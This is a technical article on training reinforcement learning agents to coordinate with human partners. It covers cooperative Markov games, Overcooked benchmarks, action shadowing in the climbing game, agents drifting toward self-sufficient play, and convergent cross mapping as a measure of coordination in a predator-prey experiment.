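# Coordination as a training objective for reinforcement learning agents that work with humans

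## Training agents by reinforcement to work with people

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent observes its situation, chooses actions, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When an agent will work with a person, its designers usually reward it only for the task itself, such as for each meal the pair serves. They expect coordination to follow, since a team that works well together should earn more. Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018), in *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, doubted that it follows reliably, and proposed measuring coordination directly and including that measure in what the agent learns to optimise.

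### The learning problem

The usual mathematical model of two agents at one task is a two-player Markov game. In the version that Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, use, it has four parts:

- a set of states S, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions for each player, A₁ and A₂;
- a transition function T, which gives the next state once both players have acted;
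- a reward function R, which assigns a number to a state and a pair of actions.

The players act at the same time. In a cooperative game both receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. Each player has its own policy, and together the two policies determine how the game tends to go. What each player tries to maximise is the expected return, the discounted sum of all rewards still to come:

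E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here Rₜ is the shared reward at step t, E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 20 that arrives after a hundred steps adds about 7.3 to the return.

At the outset the agent has no idea which actions pay. Q-learning, the method on which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds much of his account, keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the return that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards. After every step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

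Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally takes a random one because it can't learn about actions it never tries. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that preceded high returns. One such method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is common in research on agents that work in pairs.

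A second learner complicates this because r and s′ now also depend on what the partner does. Suppose a cook who lays an onion on a counter earns 20 points if the partner picks it up and nothing otherwise. Early in training, the partner moves almost at random and picks up the onion one time in ten, so the cook's action is worth 2 points on average. Later, the partner picks it up nine times in ten, and the same action is worth 18. The cook's early estimate is now far too low, even though the kitchen itself has not changed.

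If a partner's policy stays fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning can look for a best response, the policy that earns the most reward with that partner. If both keep learning, each one's best response changes as the other does, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that learning is then not guaranteed to converge. A single Q-learner that sees the whole state will reach the best policy under mild conditions, but Amato knows of no multi-agent algorithm with a comparable guarantee when each agent sees only part of the state. In October 2026, *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* still listed simultaneous adaptation and partial views of the state among the field's difficulties.

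People add another kind of uncertainty because they make mistakes and have habits that no copy of the agent shares. In a competitive game this does the agent little harm, because an opponent's mistakes only increase its reward. When the agent and the person share a reward, the person's mistakes can reduce it for both. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) show this with a toy game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The agent takes a branch that gives both players 8 if the person then makes the best move. The person makes the other move, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

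### Overcooked

Most of the experiments on this subject take place in a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks move about a small grid of floor tiles, counters, pots and dispensers. Making a soup takes these steps:

1. Fetch an onion from a dispenser and put it in a pot, three times over.
2. Wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks.
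3. Fetch a dish and fill it from the pot.
4. Carry the dish to the serving area.

Each soup served gives both players 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves an item depending on the tile the cook faces. A cook can hold only one item at a time.

An agent that starts out acting at random rarely finishes a soup, so it rarely earns the twenty points for one. To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues also gave their agents small rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and taking a soup out of the pot, and they reduced these rewards to zero as training went on. Adding terms to the reward was thus already normal practice in this environment, but all of these terms concerned the soup rather than the partner.

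The layout of the kitchen determines how much the cooks depend on each other. In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the room in two. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one side as having the onions and dishes, and the other as having access to the pots and the serving area. Neither cook can serve a soup alone, so the onions and dishes have to be passed over the counter. Counter Circuit is a loop of corridor around a long central counter, and either cook can walk the whole loop and do every step. Carroll and colleagues estimate that one person working alone there could earn roughly 180 points, or nine soups, in a game of about 1,200 steps. Two cooks can avoid much of the walking if one passes onions across the counter to the other, but they have to discover this and both do their part.

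Forced Coordination is a case of required cooperation, meaning that the task is impossible unless both partners take part, while in Counter Circuit cooperation is optional. The distinction comes from research on automated planning. In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) asked which problems a single agent cannot solve and proved that no efficient procedure can determine this in general, although in a small kitchen it is clear from the map.

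Overcooked is still heavily used. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) counts it among the most widely used benchmarks of its kind, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of human-machine teams, tests on layouts chosen because solo routines do not score well there. A high score on these layouts is stronger evidence of coordination than a high score in a kitchen where one cook could have earned it alone.

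### Partners in training and in testing

The easiest way to give a learning agent a partner is self-play, in which one training run produces both players, usually two copies of one policy, and adjusts them together to maximize their joint score. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs after they have been trained. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents for each of the standard layouts and compared their self-play and cross-play scores. In Cramped Room, a tiny kitchen with a single pot, the agents averaged 259 points in self-play and 257 in cross-play. In Counter Circuit, they averaged 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play.

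Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with a partner never met in training, without time to adapt first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its present form and illustrates it with a game in which two players, out of sight of each other, each pull one of ten identical levers and score a point if they choose the same one. Partners who trained together can settle on a particular lever and score every time. Their choice is a convention, an arbitrary way of matching actions that works only if both partners have learned it. Two strangers picking at random will match one time in ten. Cross-play, which pairs agents trained separately by the same method, serves as an inexpensive test of zero-shot coordination, on the reasoning that an agent that fails with these partners is unlikely to do better with a person.

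Researchers build a closer stand-in for a person, called a human proxy, by training a model on human play. Carroll and colleagues recorded about sixteen games between pairs of people on each layout and trained networks to predict a player's next action from the situation, a technique called behaviour cloning. They made two models from separate halves of the recordings, one to train agents with and one to test them with. The proxies for Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit played clearly worse than an average person. No proxy adapts during a game, whereas the people in the same study learned what the agent was likely to do and worked around it.

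### Reward, coordination and cooperation

Scores like these measure task reward, which the environment gives for the job itself, so a high score does not prove teamwork. Coordination is the dependence of one agent's actions on another's, and it can help the task, harm it or make no difference. Cooperation is coordination that serves the shared goal.

Two cooks in Counter Circuit can illustrate the difference between task reward, coordination and cooperation. If one cook carries every onion and serves every soup while the partner stands in a corner, the team earns task reward without coordinating. If the cooks pass a single onion back and forth over the counter for the whole game, coordination is high because each one's actions depend closely on the other's, but they make no soup. If one cook puts onions on the counter and the partner moves them to the pot, their coordination helps make soup,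 so they are cooperating. An observer who sees only the score could not distinguish this pair from a single cook who did all the work and earned as much.

Biswas and colleagues examined agents from two published training methods, COLE and HSP, each paired with a copy of itself in Counter Circuit. Both pairs scored 120. The researchers also counted cases in which one cook's action made possible a later action by the other and the object involved ended up in the finished task. The COLE pair averaged 10.23 such cases and the HSP pair 1.82, a more than fivefold difference that the reward alone did not reveal. The count covers only dependence that passes through objects, so it would miss a cook who steps aside to let the partner through, and the HSP agents may have coordinated in ways it does not register.

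Researchers use these words loosely. Barton and colleagues, for example, define "collaboration" as the amount of causal influence between agents' actions. This is coordination in the sense above, and the influence does not have to be beneficial.

### The 2018 proposal

The idea of training agents directly for coordination came from a three-page paper by Barton and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, written for an October 2018 symposium on adversary-aware learning and cybersecurity in Arlington, Virginia. The paper started from the problem of defence against attack. An attacker who benefits when an agent fails is, in effect, another player with the opposite reward, and to limit the damage, the agent has to fit its actions to the attacker's. Barton and colleagues therefore treated resistance to attack as one case of the general problem of acting well among other agents, and their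 notion of coordination covers opponents as well as partners.

Barton, Waytowich and colleagues had a recent result of their own to build on. In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning* (2018), they had used what was then a leading multi-agent algorithm to train three simulated predators to chase a prey. The trained predators far outscored two hand-written strategies but showed almost no measurable coordination. Their movements showed hardly more dependence on each other than those of predators programmed to run straight at the prey.

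This led to the symposium paper's central claim that coordination should be "a direct objective of learning" rather than left to emerge from the demands of the task. In practice, designers would compute a coordination measure, a number for how much the partners' actions depend on each other, and add it to the training objective as a second reward or as a term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. This addition can be called a coordination drive. The authors thought coordination was as important for learning as performance, and possibly more important.

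The paper discusses working with people in only one paragraph, near the end. The authors suggest that an agent that finds a person too hard to model may coordinate as little as possible and get what reward it can that way. They expected agents with coordination in their objective to "only seek out policies that are well integrated with the actions of their partners". The paper offers no evidence for this, and its definition of coordination gives a reason for doubt, since an agent's actions can depend heavily on a partner's without suiting the partner. The authors also expected that agents pushed to coordinate as much as possible would probably fall into elaborate joint oscillations and neglect the task.

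They proposed an experiment to find out, but did not report running one. Three predators would again chase a prey, but their learning would now include a coordination term. This term would be computed by convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology for detecting whether one series of measurements drives another. The experimenters could then vary how much coordination the agents had to reach and observe the effect on the chase. The design included no human participants, so even a clear success would not have tested the claims in the paragraph about human partners.

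The proposal raises three questions. What should a coordination measure count, if dependence between partners can be useful, useless or harmful? How should the measure be used in training, and how much weight should it have relative to the task reward? Does the resulting agent serve its human partner better than an agent trained on the task alone?

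## How learning drifts toward self-sufficient play

Self-sufficient play is a policy that collects what reward it can without depending on the partner. In Counter Circuit, where one cook can do every step, a self-sufficient agent would fetch all its own onions and ignore any that its partner left on the counter. Training can lead to such play even when both players receive the same reward and would earn more by cooperating. This can happen because the partner was erratic early in training or is a person the agent can't predict.

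A small game illustrates both cases. In each round, the agent either relies on the human to pass it onions or works alone, and the human either passes them or doesn't. Both players receive the reward in the table.

| | Human passes | Human does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agent relies | 10 | 0 |
| Agent works alone | 6 | 6 |

The best outcome requires both players. If the agent relies on the human to bring onions and none arrive, the team serves nothing, whereas working alone gives a reward of 6 whatever the human does.

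### How an erratic partner hides the better solution

Suppose a second learning program plays the human's part and, early in training, passes at random in half the rounds. Relying on it then yields a reward of 10 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, so the agent's estimate for relying settles near 5, while its estimate for working alone settles at 6. Although the agent has received the 10 many times by then, it chooses by the average, so it stops relying except when it explores.

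Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, call this action shadowing. The reward depends on the joint action, the combination of what both players do, but an ordinary Q-learner keeps values only for its own actions. The value it learns for its action aᵢ is therefore an average over the joint actions a:

Q(aᵢ) = Σ p(a | aᵢ) Q(a)

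Here p(a | aᵢ) is the probability that the joint action a occurs when the agent chooses aᵢ, which depends on the partner. An individual action shadows a joint action if it is the agent's best choice given how the partner behaves, but every outcome it allows is worth less than the joint action. Working alone shadows the combination of relying and passing because it is the better choice, at 6 against 5, but can never lead to the 10. Fulda and Ventura proved that cooperative Q-learners will play optimally as a group if no individual action shadows the best joint action, each agent learns its own best policy, and there is only one best solution.

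Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, define a shadowed equilibrium from the payoffs alone. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy. Write U for the expected return, π̄ for the policies in the equilibrium and π̂ for some other pair of policies. Then π̂ shadows π̄ if, for some player i and some policy πᵢ,

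U(πᵢ, π̄₋ᵢ) < min U(πⱼ, π̂₋ⱼ)

The subscript −i means "everyone except i", and the minimum is over every player j and every policy πⱼ that player could adopt. The condition holds when one player's deviation from the good equilibrium can leave the team with less than the worst result of any single player's deviation from the alternative. In the kitchen, if the agent relies on the human and the human fails to pass, the team gets 0. If the alternative is that the agent works alone and the human passes, the worst result of one player's deviation is 6. Since 0 is less than 6, relying and passing form a shadowed equilibrium.

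The two definitions give different results once the partner improves. When the partner passes in more than 60 percent of rounds, relying on it becomes the agent's best choice, and action shadowing ends. The equilibrium still meets Matignon and colleagues' condition, because the payoffs have not changed.

The partner's improvement depends in turn on the agent. When the agent works alone, the team gets 6 whether or not the partner passes, so the partner learns about passing only from rounds in which the agent relies on the partner. In those rounds, the team gets 10 if the partner passes and 0 otherwise, so two learners that keep exploring should eventually learn to get the 10.

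A small penalty for passing can prevent this. Suppose the team's reward falls from 6 to 5 when the partner wastes time passing an onion that the agent doesn't collect. If the agent relies on the partner in a fraction x of rounds, the average reward is 10x + 5(1 − x) with passing and 6(1 − x) without it. Passing is better only if x exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. An agent that works alone except in one round in ten, when it explores by choosing at random between its two actions, relies on the partner in only 5 percent of rounds. The partner therefore learns not to pass, which makes working alone the agent's best choice.

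### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the standard test for this failure, the climbing game. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
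| Player 1: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both players choose A. But Matignon and colleagues calculated that if player 2 chooses at random, A gives player 1 the lowest average result, −6.33, compared with −5.67 for B and 1.67 for C.

Claus and Boutilier followed pairs of learners through the game. Both learners soon settled on C, for a payoff of 5. Player 1 then found that B yields 6 while player 2 stays at C, and switched to B. Player 2 found that switching to B as well raised the payoff to 7. They stayed there because a player who tries A while the other plays B gives both players −30. If player 2 mixed only A and B, it would have to choose A in more than 73 percent of rounds before A became player 1's best action.

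Claus and Boutilier proved that such learners will almost surely reach some equilibrium if their exploration decreases in a suitable way, but it need not be the best one. They also tried learners that could see the partner's actions and kept a separate value for each joint action. These did little better, because they still weighted the joint values by how often the partner had chosen each action, so an agent that has learned the reward of 11 can still avoid A.

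Matignon and colleagues ran the climbing game 500 times with ordinary Q-learners, using exploration settings chosen to give the best results, and the pair reached the payoff of 11 in 16 percent of trials. In a related game with a penalty of −100 for certain mismatches, Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that learners would settle for 2 instead of 10. Matignon and colleagues nevertheless got ordinary Q-learners to reach 10 in 97 percent of trials, but they had tuned the exploration largely by trial and error, and changing a single setting could turn success into failure.

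The problem also occurs when agents use neural networks instead of small tables of values. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of the climbing game in which two simulated firefighters move around a grid and each make an irreversible choice that decides the outcome. They trained neural networks with two methods designed to resist shadowing. The agents mostly learned good joint policies when they could see each other choose, but learned worse ones when they couldn't.

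More data would not necessarily help either. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a grid where a partner's small deviation at the best meeting place brings a 10-point penalty, while a worse meeting place is less sensitive to deviations. The ordinary algorithm concentrated on the worse place even when its values were computed exactly rather than estimated from samples. *QSIM* (2026) still uses a rearranged climbing game as a difficult test of new algorithms.

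Economists call this a conflict between payoff dominance, which favours the equilibrium with the highest reward, and risk dominance, which favours the one that is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), independent learners that explore end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium under a wide range of conditions, even though the players have no conflict of interest. The paper's two-action example doesn't show this, however. A mismatch in that example carries the same penalty whichever action the agent took, so an agent with a random partner has no reason to avoid the better action. Agents drift toward self-sufficient play only when they have an alternative that is less exposed to the partner's mistakes, such as working alone in the kitchen.

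### Optimism and its cost

Several remedies make the learner optimistic about its partner. In distributed Q-learning, the agent keeps the highest value it has seen for each action, assuming that its partner will eventually cooperate. In the kitchen, it would value relying on its partner at 10 after a single successful round. Matignon and colleagues found that this method reached the payoff of 11 in every trial of the ordinary climbing game. They then changed the payoff for a joint choice of B from 7 to either 14 or 0 with equal chance. The optimistic learners valued B at 14, and their success rate fell to 7 percent.

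Hysteretic Q-learning, an earlier method from the same group, compromises by raising estimates quickly and lowering them slowly. It reached the payoff of 11 in every trial of the ordinary game and in 82 percent of trials with the random payoff. If such an agent in the kitchen raised its estimates ten times as fast as it lowered them, and its partner passed at random half the time, its estimate for relying on the partner would hover around 9.1, well above the 6 for working alone.

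An optimistic agent treats missing onions as a temporary part of training. This is useful if the partner is another learner that will soon pass reliably. But a person may keep passing only half the time, in which case the agent keeps relying on them and earns 5 a round instead of 6.

### A human who is hard to predict

Now suppose the partner is a person who has finished learning and passes in half of the rounds, for reasons the agent can't see. Before each round, the agent forecasts whether the human will pass. The forecast is right with probability q, whether or not the human passes. After a forecast of "pass", relying on the human earns an average reward of 10q. Working alone earns 6, so relying is worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.6. After a forecast of "no pass", an agent with q above 0.6 should always work alone.

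An agent that follows its forecast relies in half the rounds and works alone in the other half, so it earns on average

½ · 10q + ½ · 6 = 5q + 3

This average is 7 if the forecast is right 80 percent of the time and 8 if it is always right. Even perfect forecasts don't bring it to 10, because the human passes only half the time. If the forecast is right less than 60 percent of the time, the agent does best to work alone in every round and collect 6. Its actions then don't depend on the human's, so coordination is zero by any measure of dependence.

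The threshold is the reward for working alone divided by the reward for successful reliance. If working alone earned a reward of 9 and successful reliance earned 10, the agent's forecasts would have to be right more than 90 percent of the time to justify relying on its partner. If working alone earned nothing, as in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, any chance that the partner would pass an item would justify relying. This drift can therefore occur only in tasks where cooperation is optional.

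The threshold also affects what the agent learns about the human. Improving the forecast from 50 to 60 percent accuracy leaves the agent's best possible reward at 6. An agent that learns only from task reward therefore has no incentive to make that improvement, even if it is the first step toward a forecast that would raise the reward to 7 or 8. The results of Palmer and colleagues suggest that letting the agent see more before it commits itself could help. An agent that can watch the human carry an onion toward the counter has much less to predict.

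### What happens to passes that the agent ignores

So far the human has passed at a fixed rate. A person whose onions lie untouched on the counter will probably stop bringing them, and this makes the agent's problem harder. If the human passes with probability p, the chance of a pass after a forecast of one is

pq / [ pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ]

and relying pays only if this exceeds 0.6. At a pass rate of 50 percent, the forecast has to be right more than 60 percent of the time. If the rate drops to 30 percent, the requirement rises to 78 percent, and at 10 percent it rises to 93.

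For example, an agent might start with forecasts that are 55 percent accurate and work alone. The human notices and passes less often. By the time the agent's forecasts are 70 percent accurate, the human passes in only 30 percent of rounds, so the agent still does best to work alone. At the start, 70 percent accuracy would have been enough to make working with the human the better choice. Each player responds sensibly to the other, but together they earn 6 a round when they could earn 10.

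Records of such a pair would mislead anyone who used them to train a better forecaster. They would correctly show that this human seldom passes, but not what the human does with a partner who collects the onions. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a realistic model of human behaviour must account for the robot's behaviour, because "otherwise collaboration cannot happen".

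This feedback is inferred, and the evidence for it is indirect. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) models whether a person lets a robot handle an object or steps in. Its predictions improved when the model let the person's belief in the robot change with trust, so people do adjust to what a robot has done. But that work concerns a robot's chances of succeeding at a task, and people might react differently to a robot that succeeds by itself and ignores all help. Biswas and colleagues found trained Overcooked agents that leave people's offers unused, but this doesn't show that people then make fewer offers.

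### Is the agent being selfish?

Barton and colleagues conjectured that an agent that can't model its human partner may minimize coordination to recover some "selfishly optimal behavior". The kitchen game supports part of this conjecture, that a reward-maximizing agent will stop depending on the human when its forecasts are poor and it can work alone.

The word "selfish" doesn't fit the agent's behaviour, because both players receive the same reward. When the agent works alone for 6 instead of relying on the human for an average of 5, the human gains as much as the agent does. The agent works alone because that is its best response when it doesn't know what its partner will do, not because it is trying to minimise coordination.

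Barton and colleagues also expected shadowing mainly in complex tasks, and they considered climbing games simple enough for learners to find the best solution easily. But ordinary Q-learners found it in only 16 percent of trials, which suggests that shadowing doesn't require a complex task. Their paper discusses shadowing separately from humans who are hard to model, and the two problems need different remedies. Giving the partner time to learn can eliminate shadowing, but it may not make an unpredictable person easier to predict.

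Self-sufficient play is correct with some partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for groups of agents, includes one in the Counter Circuit kitchen where the partner never moves, and the agent has to recognise this and do everything itself. An agent trained to seek coordination above all would do badly there. Likewise, in the kitchen game, a bonus for relying on the human would lower the 0.6 threshold without making the human any more likely to pass.

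Self-sufficient play is a fault when the agent could have done better, for example by predicting the human more accurately. If the human's passes follow a pattern, such as passing whenever the pot is empty, an agent that works alone for 6 points gives up as much as 2 points a round. Better models of human behaviour are the obvious remedy, but the agent may also be able to learn the pattern during play. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes robots that choose some actions to learn about the person and others to guide the person toward a better way of doing the task.

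Guidance matters in the other case, where the human would adapt. Suppose the human would eventually pass every time if the agent reliably collected the onions. While the human still passes half the time, relying on the human earns 1 point a round less than working alone. Once the human has adapted, it earns 4 points a round more. If adapting took twenty rounds, the pair would lose 20 points and recover them in the next five.

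With a discount factor of 0.99 and no fixed end to the game, trying to coordinate is worthwhile if the human adapts within about 160 rounds. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the human will adapt, the agent should try for about 69 rounds before going back to working alone. Claus and Boutilier discussed the same trade-off for two learners. A run of penalties can be worth accepting to draw the partner toward a better equilibrium, but an agent that heavily discounts the future may not risk it. An agent that considers only the average reward from past rounds will never deliberately try.

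### Experiments that vary the partner

To test the conjecture, an experimenter would vary how predictable the partner is and measure how much the agent relies on the partner. The closest published work is *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024). Its agent, Albatross, estimates how rational its partner is and chooses its actions accordingly. In training, a temperature sets how rational the simulated partners are. At 0 the partner acts completely at random, and at 10 it plays almost optimally. In Counter Circuit, the agent's estimate of a new partner's temperature usually settles within 20 to 30 steps.

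In one Overcooked layout, a soup is ready and the partner has the shorter path to a serving area. If Albatross estimates a high temperature, it leaves the soup to the partner and fetches an onion for the next one. If it estimates a temperature near zero, it gets a dish and serves the soup itself. In Counter Circuit, Mahlau and colleagues also computed the mutual information between the two players' policies, the number of bits one player's action reveals about the other's. It rose with the temperature, and they concluded that the agent cooperates with rational partners and is self-reliant with weak ones. They also paired Albatross with a model trained on human play and set its temperature estimate by hand. Albatross's reward dropped significantly when the estimate far overstated the partner's rationality, so relying too much on a partner can reduce reward.

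These results don't isolate predictability, because a partner with a low temperature is both harder to predict and worse at cooking. Albatross might serve the soup itself because it expects the partner to be slow, even if it could predict the partner's actions exactly. The mutual information is also hard to interpret at low temperatures. If the partner acts completely at random, its actions reveal nothing about the agent's, so the measure would be zero even for an agent that stood at the counter all game waiting for onions.

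*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) disturbed the partner's behaviour in Overcooked and compared agents with different attitudes to risk. At a disturbance level of 0.3, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 percent of their performance, while several others fell below 40 percent. But the experiment measured reward, so it doesn't show whether an agent relied less on its partner or found a more robust way of working with it.

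Some evidence suggests that agents don't stop modelling a partner as easily as the conjecture implies. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents with partners that differed in how fast they did each of two parts of the job. The agents had a memory, could tell the partner which part to work on, and were rewarded only for the task. After training, the researchers could read the partner's speeds from the agent's internal state with a simple statistical model, although the agent had never been explicitly trained to represent them.

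When the researchers removed the agent's power to assign tasks, its internal state held much less information about the partner, less even than that of an agent trained with only one partner. This fits the flat stretch below the 0.6 threshold, where a better forecast doesn't increase the reward because the agent can't use it. The parallel is loose, since these agents tracked how fast a partner was rather than what it would do next, and no person would let an agent switch them between jobs at every step.

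In another experiment by the same group, the agents couldn't see their partners, who acted at random in anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of steps. Agents with memory trained with this range of partners averaged 9.43 soups, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner. Agents that learn from task reward alone can thus cope with a good deal of unpredictability, at least in simulation.

The predator experiment by Barton and colleagues is weaker support for the conjecture than it may seem. During training, each predator's value estimates were based partly on what the others were doing, so difficulty in modelling a partner is unlikely to explain their lack of coordination.

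No published experiment appears to vary only a person's predictability and measure how much an agent relies on them, so the conjecture has only indirect support. A direct test could keep the partner's skill and pass rate fixed and change only the order of the passes, with one partner passing every second round and another deciding by coin toss. An agent with memory can forecast the first partner perfectly. In the kitchen game, it should learn to rely on the first partner in half of the rounds, for an average of 8, and never on the second, for an average of 6.

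## Measuring coordination from movement: convergent cross mapping

Barton and colleagues proposed measuring coordination with convergent cross mapping. Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012) introduced this method in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* to tell whether one series of measurements influenced another, using data such as yearly catches of sardines and anchovies. For a pair of agents, the series are the paths they travel. The calculation needs only these paths, so a researcher could in principle apply it to a person and a robot without knowing how either decides where to go.

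Correlation is a poor measure of influence because it can be near zero even when two variables affect each other. Sugihara and colleagues simulated two species whose numbers affected each other through fixed equations. In some periods the two populations rose and fell together, and in others one rose as the other fell. Over 1,000 steps these periods cancelled out, leaving a correlation of 0.005. The same could happen with two hunters that sometimes run side by side and sometimes close in from opposite directions.

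### Calculating the score

If predator A keeps adjusting its course to predator B, A's path will carry traces of where B went. Cross mapping looks for these traces by trying to reconstruct B's path from A's. Let A(t) and B(t) be the two predators' positions at step t, along a single axis for simplicity. The calculation, which Sugihara and colleagues give in *Supplementary Materials for Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (2012), has six steps:

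1. Describe each moment by a list of A's recent positions, called a delay vector: a(t) = (A(t), A(t − τ), …, A(t − (E − 1)τ)). Here E is the number of positions in the list and τ is the number of time steps between them. With E = 2 and τ = 1, the path 3, 5, 6, 4 gives the vectors (5, 3), (6, 5) and (4, 6).
2. To estimate where B was at step t, find the E + 1 other moments at which A's delay vector was most similar to a(t). Call these moments t₁, t₂ and so on, and their distances from a(t) d₁, d₂ and so on, starting with the closest.
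3. Give the closer matches more weight: uᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / d₁), and wᵢ = uᵢ / Σ uⱼ.
4. Average B's actual positions at those moments, using the weights: B̂(t) = Σ wᵢ B(tᵢ).
5. Do this for every step, and calculate the correlation ρ between the estimates B̂ and B's true positions.
6. Repeat the calculation with longer and longer stretches of the record, and check whether ρ rises.

For example, with E = 2 there are three matches. If their distances are 1, 2 and 3, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If B was at positions 4, 5 and 7 at those moments, the estimate of its position now is about 4.5.

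The method uses a short history because a single position gives too little information. A predator at position 5 could be heading left or right, and its partner might be somewhere different in each case. The mathematician Floris Takens proved more generally that, in a deterministic system, a long enough history of one variable usually determines the state of the whole system, including variables that nobody measured.

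The method is called "convergent" because its last step checks whether the estimates improve as the record gets longer. A longer record contains closer matches to any given moment. If A responds to B, closer matches in A's history correspond to closer matches in B's position, so the estimates of B improve until noise limits them. Estimates based on a chance resemblance between the two paths do not improve in this way. Sugihara and colleagues consider this improvement the key difference between causation and simple correlation.

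### Which way the influence runs

If A's path recovers B's, then B influenced A, though it is easy to mistake this for A influencing B. In an example from Sugihara and colleagues, records of fish numbers can be used to estimate past weather because the weather affects the fish, but weather records can't be used in the same way to estimate fish numbers, because fish don't affect the weather.

Mønster, Fusaroli and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring causality from noisy time series data*, tested this on a pair of equations in which x weakly influenced y and y had no effect on x. They calculated ρ for records of increasing length L and fitted the curve

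ρ(L) = α exp(−γL) + ρ∞

where ρ∞ is the level that the score approaches, γ is how fast it gets there, and α is a constant that helps the curve fit. The estimates of x from y's record approached a correlation of 0.71, while the estimates of y from x's record approached only 0.096. The higher score belongs to the reconstruction of the cause from the effect.

Influence can also run both ways. Sugihara and colleagues analysed a laboratory culture of the microbe *Didinium* and its prey, *Paramecium*. They could estimate each population from the other's record, but the estimates of the predator were more accurate than those of the prey. They concluded that the predator controls the prey more strongly than the reverse.

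Cross mapping also counts influence that passes through a third party. If foxes eat rabbits and rabbits eat grass, cross mapping treats foxes and grass as causally linked. Two predators can be linked in the same way without noticing each other, if one makes the prey turn and the other turns to follow the prey.

### The predator-prey experiment

Barton and colleagues used the score on three identical predators chasing one prey around a flat, bounded arena. The prey could accelerate 33 percent faster than a predator and reach a 25 percent higher top speed, so a single predator would find it extremely hard to catch. Whenever any predator touched the prey, all three predators received the same reward and the prey received a penalty. The prey learned to escape in every condition, while the researchers compared three kinds of predator:

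- Chasers accelerated straight towards the prey at all times and took no account of each other.
- Spring predators also headed for the prey, but simulated springs between them pushed and pulled on their movements.
- Trained predators learned by multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG).

In MADDPG, each agent has two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes in what the agent observes and outputs a single action. The critic estimates how much reward will follow. During training, each critic also receives the states and actions of the other agents, so its estimate can account for what the whole group is doing. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. After training, the agent uses only the actor to choose actions.

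Training lasted 100,000 episodes of 25 steps each. The researchers then switched learning off and recorded ten episodes of 2,000 steps for each kind of predator.

For these tests they made one of the three predators move like a double pendulum instead of chasing the prey. A double pendulum is a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end, and its motion is irregular but completely determined by physics. They made this change because three predators following the same prey will have related paths even if they ignore each other, and cross mapping could mistake this for influence between them. The pendulum predator's motion didn't depend on the prey, so the prey could no longer explain a resemblance between its path and the others'. If its motion could still be recovered from the other predators' paths, they must have been responding to it.

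| Predators | Mean reward per episode (log-scaled) | Standard deviation | Influence of the pendulum predator on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | 0.66 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Spring | 4.29 | 0.92 | Strong |
| Trained with MADDPG | 13.70 | 2.57 | Barely detectable |

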